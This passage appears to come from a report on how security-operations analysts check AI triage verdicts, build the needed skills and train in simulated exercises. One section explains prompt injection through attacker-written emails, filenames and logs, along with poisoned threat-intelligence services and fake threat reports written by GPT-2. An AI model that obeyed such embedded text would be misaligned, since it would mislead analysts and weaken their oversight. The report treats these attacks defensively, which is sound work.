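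The other checks settle the firm's case. The backup log shows a transfer of about 40 GB every night, finishing at about 02:45. The analyst calls the storage administrator on a number from the staff directory, and the administrator confirms that the firm owns the destination and that the same volumes arrived there. The file log shows reads only from folders on the backup list.

The analyst then looks at neighbouring activity, which means the same server in the hours around the transfers, the same account on other machines, and other machines that contacted the same destination. Two more file servers send their backups there. The account has signed in only from the backup server, and no unfamiliar program has run on FS-02. Nothing in the records now needs an intruder to explain it, so the analyst rejects the AI verdict and closes the lead with this note:

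> I closed this lead as harmless because the activity was an approved nightly backup. The firewall, backup log and storage records show the same volume for all 36 nights. The storage administrator confirmed ownership by phone. In the 90 days I searched, svc-backup signed in only from the backup server. I did not check the contents of the stored files. This lead should be reopened if the destination changes, the volumes stop matching, or the account signs in from anywhere else.

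The note lets a colleague repeat the checks and see what they did not cover. It also helps whoever adjusts the detector. A rule that ignores all night-time transfers from FS-02 would stop the false alarm, but it would also hide a real theft at the same hour. A safer rule would ignore only transfers to the firm's own storage that match the backup log.

### When the backup account has been stolen

Suppose the analyst gets the same report about the same server, with the same change ticket, but an intruder has stolen the password to svc-backup. The intruder copies contracts to rented storage at the same cloud provider, starting at 01:00 because the backup starts then. An analyst who checks only the ticket will mistake the theft for a backup and close the report.

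The first warning sign appears in the longer search. Transfers began 36 nights ago, as before, but they rose from about 12 GB a night to 40 GB in the last seven nights. The backup program's log and the firm's storage records still show 12 GB a night, so the backup doesn't explain the other 28 GB a night, or 196 GB over the week.

The surrounding activity shows how it happened. Eight days ago, at 23:10, svc-backup signed in from a laptop in the accounts department, which a backup account has no reason to do. Since then it has opened contract folders that are not on the backup list. The first version of the case had the same kinds of records, and the analyst had to read them to know that the account was behaving normally.

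The analyst escalates the case at once. Disabling svc-backup will stop the theft, but it will also stop the real backup, and the intruder may be able to delete earlier copies with the same account. The Tier 2 analyst has to cut off the account, protect those copies, and save the logs before anyone rebuilds the server or the laptop.

In this version the AI verdict was right, although the destination was at most partly new and the report had no evidence that the account was compromised. In the first version, the traffic measurements were correct but the verdict was wrong. A mistake in a report is therefore a reason to keep checking, but it doesn't settle whether the verdict is right. If the agent had found the change ticket itself and labelled the transfers "benign: scheduled backup", the same shortcut would have led the analyst into an error of commission.

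### Text that an attacker wrote

An intruder can also influence what the AI reads, because much of the text in a SOC's records comes from outsiders. The sender of an email writes its subject and body, a visitor to a website controls some of what the site logs about the visit, and anyone who can create a file can choose its name. An AI agent that searches logs and mailboxes reads this text along with the measurements.

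The text can mislead the agent with false information, such as a program name that makes a theft look like a backup. It can also contain wording that the model treats as an instruction, which security specialists call prompt injection. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it has looked up as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart, so a sentence in an email may affect the verdict on that email. Text that isn't hostile can also cause errors, such as the Companion's mistaken malware finding, which came from a reference link in the alert.

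An analyst can limit the damage by asking who could have written each piece of evidence. In the backup case, a thief could choose the name of the copying program but would find it much harder to alter the firewall's count of outgoing data. If a verdict rests mainly on names, messages or descriptions that an outsider supplied, the analyst needs to find support for it elsewhere. Limiting the agent to read-only tools also helps, because a misled agent could then write a bad report but couldn't change any systems.

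Outside sources need the same caution. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on VirusTotal, a service that collects and checks suspicious files. The attacker uploaded altered copies of a ransomware program, and detection systems that relied on the service then classified the copies as that ransomware.

Ranade and colleagues also produced the best-known evidence that professionals can accept invented threat reports. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, their review of 74 studies. Ranade's team further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on security news, vulnerability records and reports about hacking groups. They then gave it the first sentence of each of 56 genuine texts, and it wrote a fake version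 of each text. Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each labelled 28 genuine and 28 fake texts as true or fake. No one saw both a genuine text and the fake version of it.

| | Judged true | Judged fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 (74%) | 74 (26%) | 280 |
| Fake texts | 220 (79%) | 60 (21%) | 280 |

The professionals accepted the fakes at least as often as the genuine texts. They got 266 of 560 judgements right, or 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match its own counts.) With only ten participants, the five-point gap between the two acceptance rates means little, but there is no sign that experience helped them tell the texts apart.

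The participants could not use search engines or any other outside source, so the experiment tested whether a report sounded true to them, not whether they could check it. One fake described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, as Russian, and another gave the wrong version number and type of attack for a real software flaw. An analyst could have caught either by looking up the group or the flaw. Today's models write far more fluently than GPT-2, so judging a report by its style is probably even less useful now.

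*An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, by Janku, Xiao and Caris, proposes using language models to judge whether reported threats are authentic. A model that reads only the report would have no more information than the ten professionals had, so its value depends on the independent records it can consult. Little is also known about how well AI agents cope with deliberate deception. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed a set of agents and found that researchers had evaluated them only under benign conditions.

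### What analysts asked, checked and ignored

Two field studies show how much of this checking happens in practice. In both, doctoral students worked inside a SOC, built AI tools for its analysts and watched the analysts use them. The two research teams overlap, and both evaluated tools they had built.

At the university SOC, analysts at first refused to rely on the Companion's text. It reported its search results correctly, but one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, and analysts ran only three tickets through it in the first four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. In the last four weeks, analysts used the Companion for about 48% of the SOC's tickets, though the report layout had also improved by then. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105 later tickets and added their own images on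 51.

A screenshot is good evidence that the model didn't make up a search result, because a separate program captures the page. But it cannot show that the software ran the right search. In the backup case, a screenshot of the seven-day search would be authentic, but the destination would still look new.

The researchers counted 31 interventions by analysts while using the Companion, and these follow the steps of the backup case only loosely:

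| What the analyst did | Times |
|---|---|
| Demanded raw evidence, such as a full log entry | 6 |
| Asked for a different format or length | 5 |
| Pointed out a skipped step | 4 |
| Supplied data the tools could not fetch | 4 |
| Disputed a fact or the use of a tool | 3 |
| Supplied local knowledge | 3 |
| Asked for a wider search | 2 |
| Other, including one request to explain a source | 4 |

A request for a wider search exposed the false claim of a new destination in the backup case, but such requests were among the rarest. Analysts also did some of the work outside the conversation. On 12 tickets, they filled in the device, user or traffic details themselves because the Companion's searches had returned nothing. The study counted only messages and edits, so it doesn't show how often analysts read the raw search results.

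Banstola and colleagues were reassured about over-trust because analysts changed verdicts and caught some errors. They add that analysts had reason to be careful because they used the tool at their own risk, without official approval. That caution may fade, and one analyst already said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

In the second study, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months at a multinational company with 18 participants, mostly analysts, and built tools that included a query builder, which wrote searches for the SIEM. Its first version couldn't take in the details of an alert, so it filled some search fields with generic or made-up values. This is risky because a search for a made-up address can run normally and find nothing, and an analyst could take the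 empty result to mean that all is well. Analysts used the tool more after the researchers added a box for log records and the analysts contributed searches from their own work.

Analysts at the company treated the AI's output as provisional. They considered whether they could inspect a result quickly, whether the tool gave stable answers to similar questions, and whether it saved more effort than checking it took. These are sensible reasons to adopt or abandon a tool, but they are weak tests of whether a particular verdict is correct. For example, an agent could consistently mistake the firm's morning backup for theft. Hahn and colleagues based their account on field notes, meetings and interviews, and they don't report how often analysts checked outputs or how many errors they caught.

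Another of their tools drafted reports on the causes of an incident. The researchers instructed it to cite evidence for each contributing factor, list gaps and assumptions, and mark missing information as unavailable. A report that follows these instructions is easier to check, but the model may not always follow them. One new recruit described starting investigations with this tool to get an idea of how to approach them. That may help a beginner, but it also lets the software influence which records the beginner opens first.

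Few leads can be checked as thoroughly as the one in the backup case. The two heaviest users of the Companion typically closed a ticket 8 to 10 minutes after loading it, including the time the software took to run. That may be enough for a familiar alert, but it leaves little time to call an administrator or compare three sets of volumes. A SOC could reserve the longer check for leads that involve important servers, powerful accounts or actions that are hard to undo.

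An analyst can leave a useful record even after a quick check. When analysts in the university SOC closed the Companion's "uncertain" cases as benign, they deleted the stated uncertainty. This was reasonable for the tunnel alerts, because tunnels are ordinary on a campus, but a colleague who reads only "benign" can't tell whether the analyst knew that or guessed. One sentence naming the device's owner and explaining why the tunnel was expected would make that clear.

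## Which skills does supervising AI require?

To write that sentence, the analyst has to know what a tunnel is, who owns the device and why students on that campus set tunnels up. Deciding to close the ticket when the draft says "uncertain" takes more than that knowledge. Evidence about the skills this work needs comes from people who work in SOCs, who can describe what goes wrong in their own teams; from job advertisements, which show what employers want; and from tests of junior analysts, which show what a candidate can do on the day. None of this evidence yet measures whether analysts with a particular skill catch more of an AI's mistakes.

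### What practitioners worry about

Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from the SOCs of 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, three were red teamers, who test defences by attacking them, and six were SOC managers or chief information security officers. All had used language models.

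The video interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. On an online whiteboard, each participant listed possible uses for language models in a SOC, placed them on a grid of impact and feasibility, drew a flowchart of an ideal workflow, and then argued against that design. Participants mostly rated report writing and summarising threat information as useful and feasible, and incident analysis as not yet feasible. They then rated the likelihood and impact of five risks chosen by the researchers: invented or inaccurate information, biased output, performance that worsens over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance on the model.

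In almost every interview, participants rated over-reliance on AI as the highest risk, above invented facts. They feared it mainly because it leads to missed attacks, and one security chief said a SOC gets no second chance to fix such a mistake. Invented facts seemed more manageable. About half the participants blamed them on missing context, such as details of a customer's systems, which a SOC could in principle supply. But the two risks overlap, because an invented fact does most of its harm when an analyst believes it.

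Participants gave seven reasons why people over-rely on a model. Analysts with little expertise trust it more than seniors do. Constant use weakens analysts' ability to check independently, and as their trust grows, they accept its answers routinely. Time pressure and exhaustion tempt them to use the model's answer as a shortcut. Fluent explanations persuade people even when they are wrong, and people who share a decision with software feel less responsible for it. Training could address the lack of expertise and the persuasiveness of fluent explanations, but the other five reasons have more to do with habits and working conditions. Even good training may bring little benefit if a SOC gives its analysts two minutes per alert.

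The interviews also suggest that SOCs' concern has shifted from false alarms to missed attacks. Earlier studies, such as the one by Alahmadi and colleagues, dealt mostly with false alarms, but one security chief told Thurner and colleagues, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The phishing trial supports this concern, since analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed more of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared.

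Most participants therefore wanted language models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, raising the share of harmless alerts that the detector flags from 2% to 5% would increase the false leads from about 200 to about 500 but find at most one more real attack. Reading these extra leads would add to the time pressure and exhaustion that participants blamed for over-reliance. One analyst also argued that acting late is riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument holds only for actions that are easy to undo.

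The countermeasures that participants proposed were further ahead than their practice:

| Proposal | How it would help | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model relevant company documents with each question | Fewer invented facts | Nearly all mentioned it; one had used it |
| Train a model further on SOC data | Fewer generic answers | Nobody had done it |
| Have people check output before it takes effect | Catches errors | Standing practice, though a few admitted to skipping it |
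| Ask a second model to check the first | Catches errors | Mostly an idea for the future |
| Show reasons and sources | Makes checking easier | Some warned that a model can argue well for a wrong answer |
| Set policies on AI use | Limits careless use | Some had policies; staff at one firm got around them |

Participants also suggested regular awareness training against over-reliance, but the study has no data on whether it works.

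The study records perceptions, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose the five risks, so the ranking shows only that over-reliance worried participants more than the other four. Many participants raised prompt injection on their own, though it was not on the list. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, and people describing their own work may overstate how carefully they check. Models also improved greatly during the interview period, so some early complaints may be out of date.

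Some participants said that only experts can reliably spot errors in a model's output, while others thought junior staff benefit most from the tool. If both are right, the people the tool helps most are the least able to check it, which matters for training.

### What employers advertise for

Employers asked for AI skills in an average of 28.5% of cybersecurity job postings in the G7 countries between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier, according to the AI Workforce Consortium's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). The consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Cisco, Google and Microsoft, used keyword searches of postings on the job site Indeed.

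Network World gave the same figures in its story about the report, but opened by saying that 78% of cybersecurity jobs now require AI skills. That number comes from the AI Workforce Consortium's *ICT in Motion* (2025), which covered 50 job roles across information technology and supporting fields such as finance and law. In 39 of those roles, or 78%, more than 10% of postings mentioned AI skills. If all 50 roles had the same number of postings, and AI skills appeared in 12% of the postings for those 39 roles and in none of the rest, the 78% would still be correct, but fewer than one posting in ten would mention AI. eWeek's *78% of ICT Job Postings in G7 Countries Expect AI Skills* has a similar mistake in its title.

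The 28.5% figure covers all cybersecurity jobs, and SOC analysts account for only about 12% of the postings. A posting counts whether the employer wants someone to build AI agents, protect them or check their work.

The consortium's profile of the SOC analyst deals more directly with supervision. It adds 13 technical skills to the 16 it lists for the role before AI agents. The additions include supervising agents, validating their output, handling cases that automation cannot, checking the quality of detections, and recognising prompt injection. The profile also lists more "durable" skills, such as critical thinking, which the consortium expects to outlast particular tools. However, it gives no percentages, so readers can't tell how many employers want each skill. The term "AI output validation" is also too vague for a trainer to know what the analyst should be able to do.

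According to the consortium, 55% of cybersecurity postings that mention AI agents asked for Python automation, 46% for writing prompts and supplying context, and 38% for coordinating agents. Model governance and evaluation, the closest of the eight listed skills to checking an AI's work, came last at 24%. The consortium argues that demand has moved from building models to directing and verifying them. Its figures support "directing" better than "verifying", although they cover many kinds of security job. Employers may assume that anyone who knows security can check an agent's output, or they may not yet have a common name for the skill.

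Other data from the same source suggest that AI experience is only part of what employers lack. In May 2026, Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders which abilities were hardest to find in entry-level candidates. They named hands-on experience with AI agents (49%), technical cybersecurity depth (48%) and human skills (45%).

Several members of the consortium sell AI products and training, which is a reason to treat its predictions more cautiously than its counts. Even an accurate count of job postings shows only what employers wrote, not whether the people they hire have the skills or ever use them. Some employers may add AI terms because their competitors do.

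### AI in the NICE framework

The NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a more formal catalogue that employers and colleges use to describe security work. It divides the work into tasks and lists the knowledge and skills each task needs. It also has broader competency areas, which now include AI Security, according to the AI Workforce Consortium.

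A competency area with that title is relevant to supervising AI, but protecting an AI system from attackers and judging whether its verdict is correct are different abilities. An analyst needs both when an attacker hides instructions in an email that an agent reads, because the analyst has to recognise the attack and distrust the verdict. Someone who is good at securing a model could still be unable to tell whether a data transfer is a backup or a theft.

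The consortium criticises NICE and similar frameworks for assuming that people perform tasks themselves, when they may now delegate a task to an AI agent and remain accountable for the result. It instead proposes five broader skill areas: technical knowledge, leading AI agents, business context, working with others, and managing oneself. It presents these as a starting point for discussion and testing.

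But checking an agent's work is also a task, so the older format can describe it. A SOC could write the task as "decide whether to accept an AI verdict on an alert". The knowledge would include which logs the agent can search and how far back it looks. The skill would be tracing each claim in the agent's report to a record. These statements are more useful to a trainer than "AI agent supervision" because they name something an analyst does.

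### A test for junior analysts

Radu, Kersten and colleagues worked with a commercial SOC that monitors networks for a university and smaller firms to develop the test in *A Test Tool to Evaluate the Skill Sets of Tier-1 Security Analysts*. They listed skills from earlier research, then met the SOC's staff every two weeks for four months to turn the list into questions. Two senior staff and two Tier 1 analysts tried out the questions.

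The result is three tests. Candidates take one at recruitment, one after initial training and one after three months of work. Most questions are multiple choice, and many require practical work:

| Skill | What the candidate does |
|---|---|
| Research | Looks up a software flaw online and explains how an attacker can use it |
| Log analysis | Picks out the log record that shows a successful connection |
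| Use of the SIEM | Finds which address had the most failed logins in a given period |
| Network knowledge | Answers questions about a recording of network traffic |
| Risk assessment | Gives an attack scenario one of five severity levels |
| Critical thinking | Chooses the next step in an investigation |
| Communication | Writes a short message asking a colleague whether to report an alert |

Candidates also rate their own skills from 1 to 5, so the SOC can compare their confidence with their performance. The comparison would also be useful for supervision, since people who overrate their ability may check the AI's work too little.

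Each multiple-choice question is normally worth one point, but the message to a colleague is worth 20. A grader gives four points for each of five required pieces of information and deducts points for irrelevant ones. The message carries so many points because Tier 1 analysts constantly hand cases to others. The recruitment test leaves out risk assessment, log analysis, use of the SIEM and writing to customers, because the SOC thought these required knowledge of its internal procedures.

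Three computer science students who wanted internships at the SOC took the recruitment test, and two of them went on to take the others:

| | Recruitment, of 54 | After training, of 69 | After three months, of 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 35 | Left | Left |
| Student 2 | 25 | 44 | 66 |
| Student 3 | 43 | 60 | 80 |

The three tests cover different skills, so Radu and colleagues combined the first two to make a fairer comparison with the last. On this comparison, Student 2's score rose from 61 to 66 out of 92 and Student 3's from 71 to 80. Most of the improvement came from the message to a colleague. Excluding that message, Student 2's score fell from 49 to 46 out of 72, and Student 3's rose from 59 to 62. Student 2 had scored zero on the message at recruitment after misunderstanding the task. A SOC that looked only at total scores could mistake better messages for better investigation.

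The case study has two or three students, so it can show that the test is workable but not that high scorers become good analysts. Radu and colleagues plan to examine that later by comparing scores with managers' independent ratings.

None of the listed skills involves judging an AI verdict, and Radu and colleagues acknowledge that AI tools raise new questions about what analysts need to know. The test's existing questions still cover much of what an analyst needs to check a lead. In the backup case, the analyst extended a search in the SIEM and found that the destination was not new, which is the kind of work the test measures. To measure supervision too, a SOC could give candidates the logs and an AI report in which some claims are right and others wrong.

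### Four groups of skills

The skills that these sources mention fall into four groups. A trainer can look for each in something the analyst does:

| Group | What it includes | An act that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge | Networks, logs, operating systems, common attacks | Opens the firewall log and points out which of the AI's claims it supports |
| Knowledge of the organisation | Its systems, their owners, normal activity, approved changes | Finds the ticket that explains a nightly transfer and calls the person who can confirm it |
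| Knowledge of how AI systems fail | Invented facts, short searches, missing context, hostile text | Asks where an indicator came from, or repeats a search over a longer period |
| Judgement about when to override | Weighing the evidence and the cost of a mistake | Accepts correct verdicts, rejects wrong ones and records the reason |

Security knowledge remains the foundation in all three sources. Thurner and colleagues report that 93% of the analysts' queries studied by Singh and colleagues matched established cybersecurity competencies, so people mostly ask language models about ordinary security work. SANS, a security training company, expects analysts to become generalists who review the work of several specialised agents. If that happens, each analyst will need to understand more fields, though perhaps in less depth.

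Knowledge of the organisation is harder to hire. The backup case in the previous section was invented, but a SOC manager described a real one to Thurner and colleagues. A language model kept flagging the company's backups as suspicious because they were large encrypted transfers at night and it had no information about the company's normal activity. Employers say little about this kind of knowledge in job advertisements because new employees have to learn it inside the SOC, from change records, colleagues and past cases.

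The third group requires an analyst to know what the agent can search, how far back it looks, which of its sources outsiders can write to, and what mistakes it has made before. For checking a lead, this matters more than knowing how to build a model, which isn't required. One security engineer told Thurner and colleagues that they used language models daily without fully understanding them. An analyst should also know what the agent is allowed to do. The AI Workforce Consortium recommends trying an agent on one category of alert and comparing its results with those of human analysts before giving it more freedom. A trainer could ask a candidate to plan such a trial, including which cases people would review and what result would count as failure.

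Testing whether analysts know when to override an AI tool requires several cases, including some where the tool's verdict is correct and some where it is wrong. A fair test also needs cases where the analyst should ask for help.

### Overriding the AI without security knowledge

The consortium argues that people must be able to read recorded network traffic to check an AI's reasoning about it. Ian Molloy, a security researcher at IBM who took part in the consortium's panel discussion, worries that people without domain expertise will keep approving an agent's recommendations.

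A simple calculation supports them. Suppose an AI is right on 92% of cases, like the simulated phishing agent, and an analyst who cannot tell right verdicts from wrong ones rejects 20% of them at random. Overall accuracy falls to about 75%, by the earlier formula for human review. Overriding the AI helps only when the analyst has some way to tell which verdicts are likely to be wrong.

That knowledge doesn't always need to be about security. In the university SOC, an analyst exposed an invented web address by asking where it had come from. In the backup case, the storage administrator could have rejected the verdict of data theft without security training, because they knew about the nightly backup. A beginner can also notice that a report contradicts itself or that its recommended action would cut staff off from their work.

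In the stolen-password version of the case, however, the administrator might have dismissed a correct warning because they would again have recognised the nightly backup. Spotting the theft required comparing records of the transfers and knowing how a backup account normally behaves. Someone without security knowledge can therefore question a verdict, and sometimes knows the innocent explanation, but cannot reliably judge whether that explanation accounts for everything in the logs.

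This suggests giving analysts different permissions depending on their skill. A new analyst could pause an AI's recommended action and ask a colleague to look, but would need more security knowledge to close a case that the AI had called malicious. During a pause, however, a real attack continues, and a senior analyst has to read the case. A certificate might help a SOC decide who is ready for more responsibility, if the exam includes wrong AI verdicts.

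Security knowledge does not guarantee good judgement either. Experience did not appear to help the professionals who read invented threat reports or the students who rated software flaws. But neither experiment gave people logs to check, a task where security knowledge should help most. Thurner and colleagues suggest comparing senior and junior analysts on the same alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while varying the model's answers and explanations. This experiment could show how much the ability to override an AI depends on security knowledge.

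## Does practice in a simulated operations centre teach analysts?

Thurner's proposed comparison would measure what analysts can already do. A SOC that hires beginners also needs to know whether practice improves them, and many SOCs and universities use simulated exercises to provide that practice. In the exercises described here, trainees investigate an incident themselves, with no AI verdict to judge. These exercises are still relevant to supervision, because an analyst who can't investigate an alert has little to check an AI's report against.

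### From the first alert to the debrief

In a cyber range exercise, trainees work on copies of real systems or on a SIEM filled with recorded data. *T1GER* (Glas, Kersten and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a commercial SOC uses in its two-week induction for Tier 1 analysts. The trainees use the same SIEM interface as the working analysts, but with two days of recorded traffic, which includes about 300,000 security events and 150 million network logs. They get their tasks and submit their answers on a separate web page.

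One scenario begins with an alert about log4j, widely used logging software that had a severe flaw. An attacker sends a server a line of text containing an address. The logging software looks up the address, and the server runs whatever the attacker has put there. The alert shows only that someone sent the text, so the trainee has to find out whether the attack worked. To do that, the trainee reads the rule that raised the alert, decides whether the threat is still relevant, looks for other alerts about the same machines, and searches the logs for a connection from the server back to the attacker's machine. If the server made that connection, the attack probably succeeded.

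Tabletop exercises replace the computer systems with discussion. A facilitator gives a team pre-written messages called injects, such as an email reporting a stolen database, and the team decides what to do. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) explain in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* that these exercises train communication and coordination more than technical skill. They are cheap to run, but instructors mark them by hand, and trainees may wait days or weeks for feedback.

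Both kinds of exercise usually end with a debrief, where trainees compare what they did with what happened in the scenario. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) calls the debrief a "hot wash" and treats it as the start of a longer period of reflection. A trainee who closed the log4j alert too early needs to see the connection they missed, or they may leave believing they got it right.

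### Hints, feedback and points

Realistic data alone does not teach anyone. A beginner facing 150 million logs can spend the whole session working out where to click. Psychologists use the term extraneous cognitive load for effort caused by how a task is presented rather than by its own difficulty. Glas and two co-authors had earlier listed teaching principles for cyber ranges, intended to reduce this load while keeping the exercise realistic. The principles cover active participation in realistic scenarios, background information, step-by-step instructions, feedback, competition and collaboration.

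The SOC's original exercise was realistic, but the learning system offered little teaching. Trainees could ask a senior analyst in the room for help, and at the end they saw which of their answers were right. Senior analysts noticed that some trainees didn't ask for help even when they needed it. When several trainees asked at once, they had to wait.

The redesign, called T1GER, kept the SIEM, the data and the tasks, and changed three things:

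- **Hints.** A trainee who can't tell which traffic triggers the rule can open a hint explaining that the arrow in the rule shows direction and that "HOME_NET" means the internal network. Each hint costs a point.
- **Feedback.** The trainee sees an explanation after every task. For example, the log4j alert is still relevant years later because some machines may never have received the repaired version.
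- **Competition.** Correct answers earn points, and a leaderboard shows the top five trainees under made-up names, along with the trainee's own rank.

Glas and colleagues left out collaboration because Tier 1 analysts usually triage alone.

### The T1GER trial

Glas and colleagues tested the redesign on students from a bachelor's course in Germany and a master's course in the Netherlands. A week beforehand, all of them attended a 90-minute lecture by a senior analyst. The students drew lots for which version to use, and the two groups worked in separate rooms. Both had 90 minutes for the same log4j alert and 16 tasks. A Tier 2 analyst answered questions in the room with the original system, while the researcher in the T1GER room helped only with technical problems.

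The analysis included 144 of the 157 students who took part, 77 with T1GER and 67 with the original. It excluded twelve who failed an attention check and one who did not complete the final questionnaire. Only 13 of the 144 had ever used a SIEM or worked in a SOC.

| Measure | T1GER | Original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation, 1–5 | 3.71 | 3.33 | d = 0.53, p = 0.011 |
| Low cognitive load, 1–5 | 3.49 | 3.01 | d = 0.56, p = 0.009 |
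| Finished within 90 minutes | 66 of 77 (86%) | 46 of 67 (69%) | p = 0.073 |
| Average minutes, finishers only | 64.9 | 73.4 | r = 0.33, p < 0.001 |

The p-values are corrected for testing eight outcomes. The d values give the gap in standard deviations, and a d of about 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect. Higher scores on the load scale mean students found the exercise less taxing.

The time saving is the best-supported result. It excludes students who ran out of time, more of whom were in the original group, so the true saving may be larger than eight minutes. The better completion rate is less certain, because it was significant before the correction (p = 0.024) but not after it. Glas and colleagues also write that T1GER students were "over three times more likely" to finish, but that figure is an odds ratio. The completion rates were 86% and 69%, so T1GER students were about a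 quarter more likely to finish.

The students rated their own motivation and cognitive load. They knew the study was comparing two teaching designs, which may have influenced their ratings of the more polished one. One item in the motivation questionnaire was about the value of "learning secure coding", which the exercise did not teach.

The trial can't show which change helped. Students opened an average of about two of the 16 hints, and those who opened more scored slightly lower on two of the knowledge measures, probably because struggling students needed more hints. Students may have liked the leaderboard partly because it was new. Nam reviewed 12 studies of gamified security training, found its effectiveness uncertain, and criticised the field for overlooking novelty and duration. The trial's single 90-minute session can't show the effect of either.

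### "Equivalent" knowledge

According to the trial's summary, T1GER maintained "equivalent knowledge outcomes". After the exercise, students answered 12 multiple-choice questions, three each on the SOC's investigation process, its SIEM, the log4j case and alert investigation in general.

| Knowledge | T1GER | Original | Mann–Whitney test | Gap after adjustment | Plausible range of the raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
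| Investigation process | 55% | 57% | U = 2,511.5, r = 0.02 | −4 points | −12 to +8 |
| SIEM | 68% | 69% | U = 2,576.5, r < 0.01 | −2 points | −10 to +8 |
| The log4j case | 57% | 58% | U = 2,548, r = 0.01 | −3 points | −11 to +9 |
| General investigation | 44% | 54% | U = 2,145, r = 0.15 | −10 points | −20 to 0 |

The Mann–Whitney test ranks all the students and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. If neither group did, U would be 2,579.5. The adjusted gaps allow for education, English, gender and SOC experience. The last column is a 95% range calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

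The word "equivalent" is based on four Mann–Whitney tests, none of which found a statistically significant difference. But a non-significant difference can mean that two groups are alike or that the study was too small to tell them apart. To show equivalence, researchers choose the largest gap that would not matter, then test whether the true gap lies within that limit. Glas and colleagues did not do this. The published figures suggest that, with a limit of ten points, SIEM knowledge and case knowledge would have passed, process knowledge would have been borderline, and general investigation would have failed.

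General investigation matters most for a new analyst, because it was meant to measure whether students could apply what they had learned to other alerts. The T1GER group scored ten points lower in this category, and the adjusted gap was significant on its own (p < 0.05). Glas and colleagues discounted this result because their statistical model as a whole explained little of the variation in scores. That is a weak reason, since the teaching method can matter even if the model's other variables, such as gender, are poor predictors. A better reason for caution is that they tested four kinds of knowledge, which made it more likely that at least one result would appear significant by chance. The safest conclusion is that T1GER did not improve knowledge and may have slightly reduced the kind that carries over to other cases.

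The trial was also smaller than planned. Glas and colleagues had calculated that they needed 198 students for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4. With 144, the chance falls to about 67%. They argue that 144 was still enough because the power calculated from the observed effects was 88.7% for motivation and 91.1% for cognitive load. But this calculation uses the same differences that produced the p-values, so a clearly significant result always appears to have had high power. The same method gives about 50% for the general investigation score and less than 10% for the other three knowledge scores.

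Neither group took the test before the exercise, and no group skipped the exercise, so the scores don't show how much students learned from either version or how much they already knew from the lecture. With four options per question, guessing alone would score about 25%. The final questionnaire also included a question on whether students would escalate the log4j alert to a Tier 2 analyst, which is the decision the exercise leads up to, but the published results omit how many answered correctly.

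In the trial, students without a senior analyst in the room to teach them finished sooner and did about as well on three of the four kinds of knowledge. This SOC has four people who regularly investigate alerts, so freeing one of them for 90 minutes would be useful even if nobody learns more.

### Practising without the tools

T1GER's students scored highest on using the SIEM, a skill that some practitioners consider the least durable. For *Tools Make Me Snore* (2025), Hahn, Cherry and colleagues talked to people who work in SOCs, who described technical skills as "perishable" because attacks and security products change, each company uses different systems, and analysts forget tools they stop using. The practitioners said that critical thinking lasts, which includes knowing how to begin an investigation, which records to ask for and how to connect pieces of evidence.

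Hahn and colleagues used this as the starting point for the Mock SOC, a training exercise in which trainees need no security tools. They built a small company network, attacked it and collected the records. They then cut each kind of record down to at most five fields, such as time, user and event number, so that a trainee could read it as a plain list. They mixed harmless records with the evidence so that the answer wasn't obvious.

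The first scenario is a data theft. Windows networks commonly have a central server that issues electronic tickets proving who each user is. An intruder who steals that server's secret key can forge tickets and pose as anyone, which is called a "golden ticket" attack. In the Mock SOC, an employee clicks a malicious link in a workplace chat. The intruder then gains an administrator's account, forges a ticket and opens a shared folder that the user has no permission to see.

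A session lasts three to four hours:

1. Trainees hear a 20- to 30-minute talk, the primer, about the technology and the attack.
2. They receive a ticket describing the incident, a diagram of the network, and a list of employees with the machines and folders each may use.
3. They investigate for about an hour and a half. To get any other record, they have to ask a researcher for it and explain why they want it.
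4. They write a report on what happened and how they worked it out.
5. The researchers present one possible route to the solution, and after a break everyone discusses the exercise.

When trainees have to ask for records, their requests show how they are reasoning. A trainee who asks for the login records because an employee opened a folder outside their department has a theory to test. A vague request, such as "everything from Tuesday", probably means the trainee has no theory. T1GER's learning system prompts trainees with the kind of information to consider at each step, so it gives them less practice in deciding where to look.

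The researchers ran the first scenario with 16 students in three sessions:

| Session | Understood the whole incident | Completed every task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Total | 7 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In the second session, the students who didn't finish had found only the malicious link. In the third, everyone started with the computer logs and had to be prompted to look at the chat messages. Some students in the first session thought they weren't allowed to search the web. Students also said the primer had made it obvious which attack to expect, so the exercise partly tested whether they could recognise something they had heard about an hour earlier.

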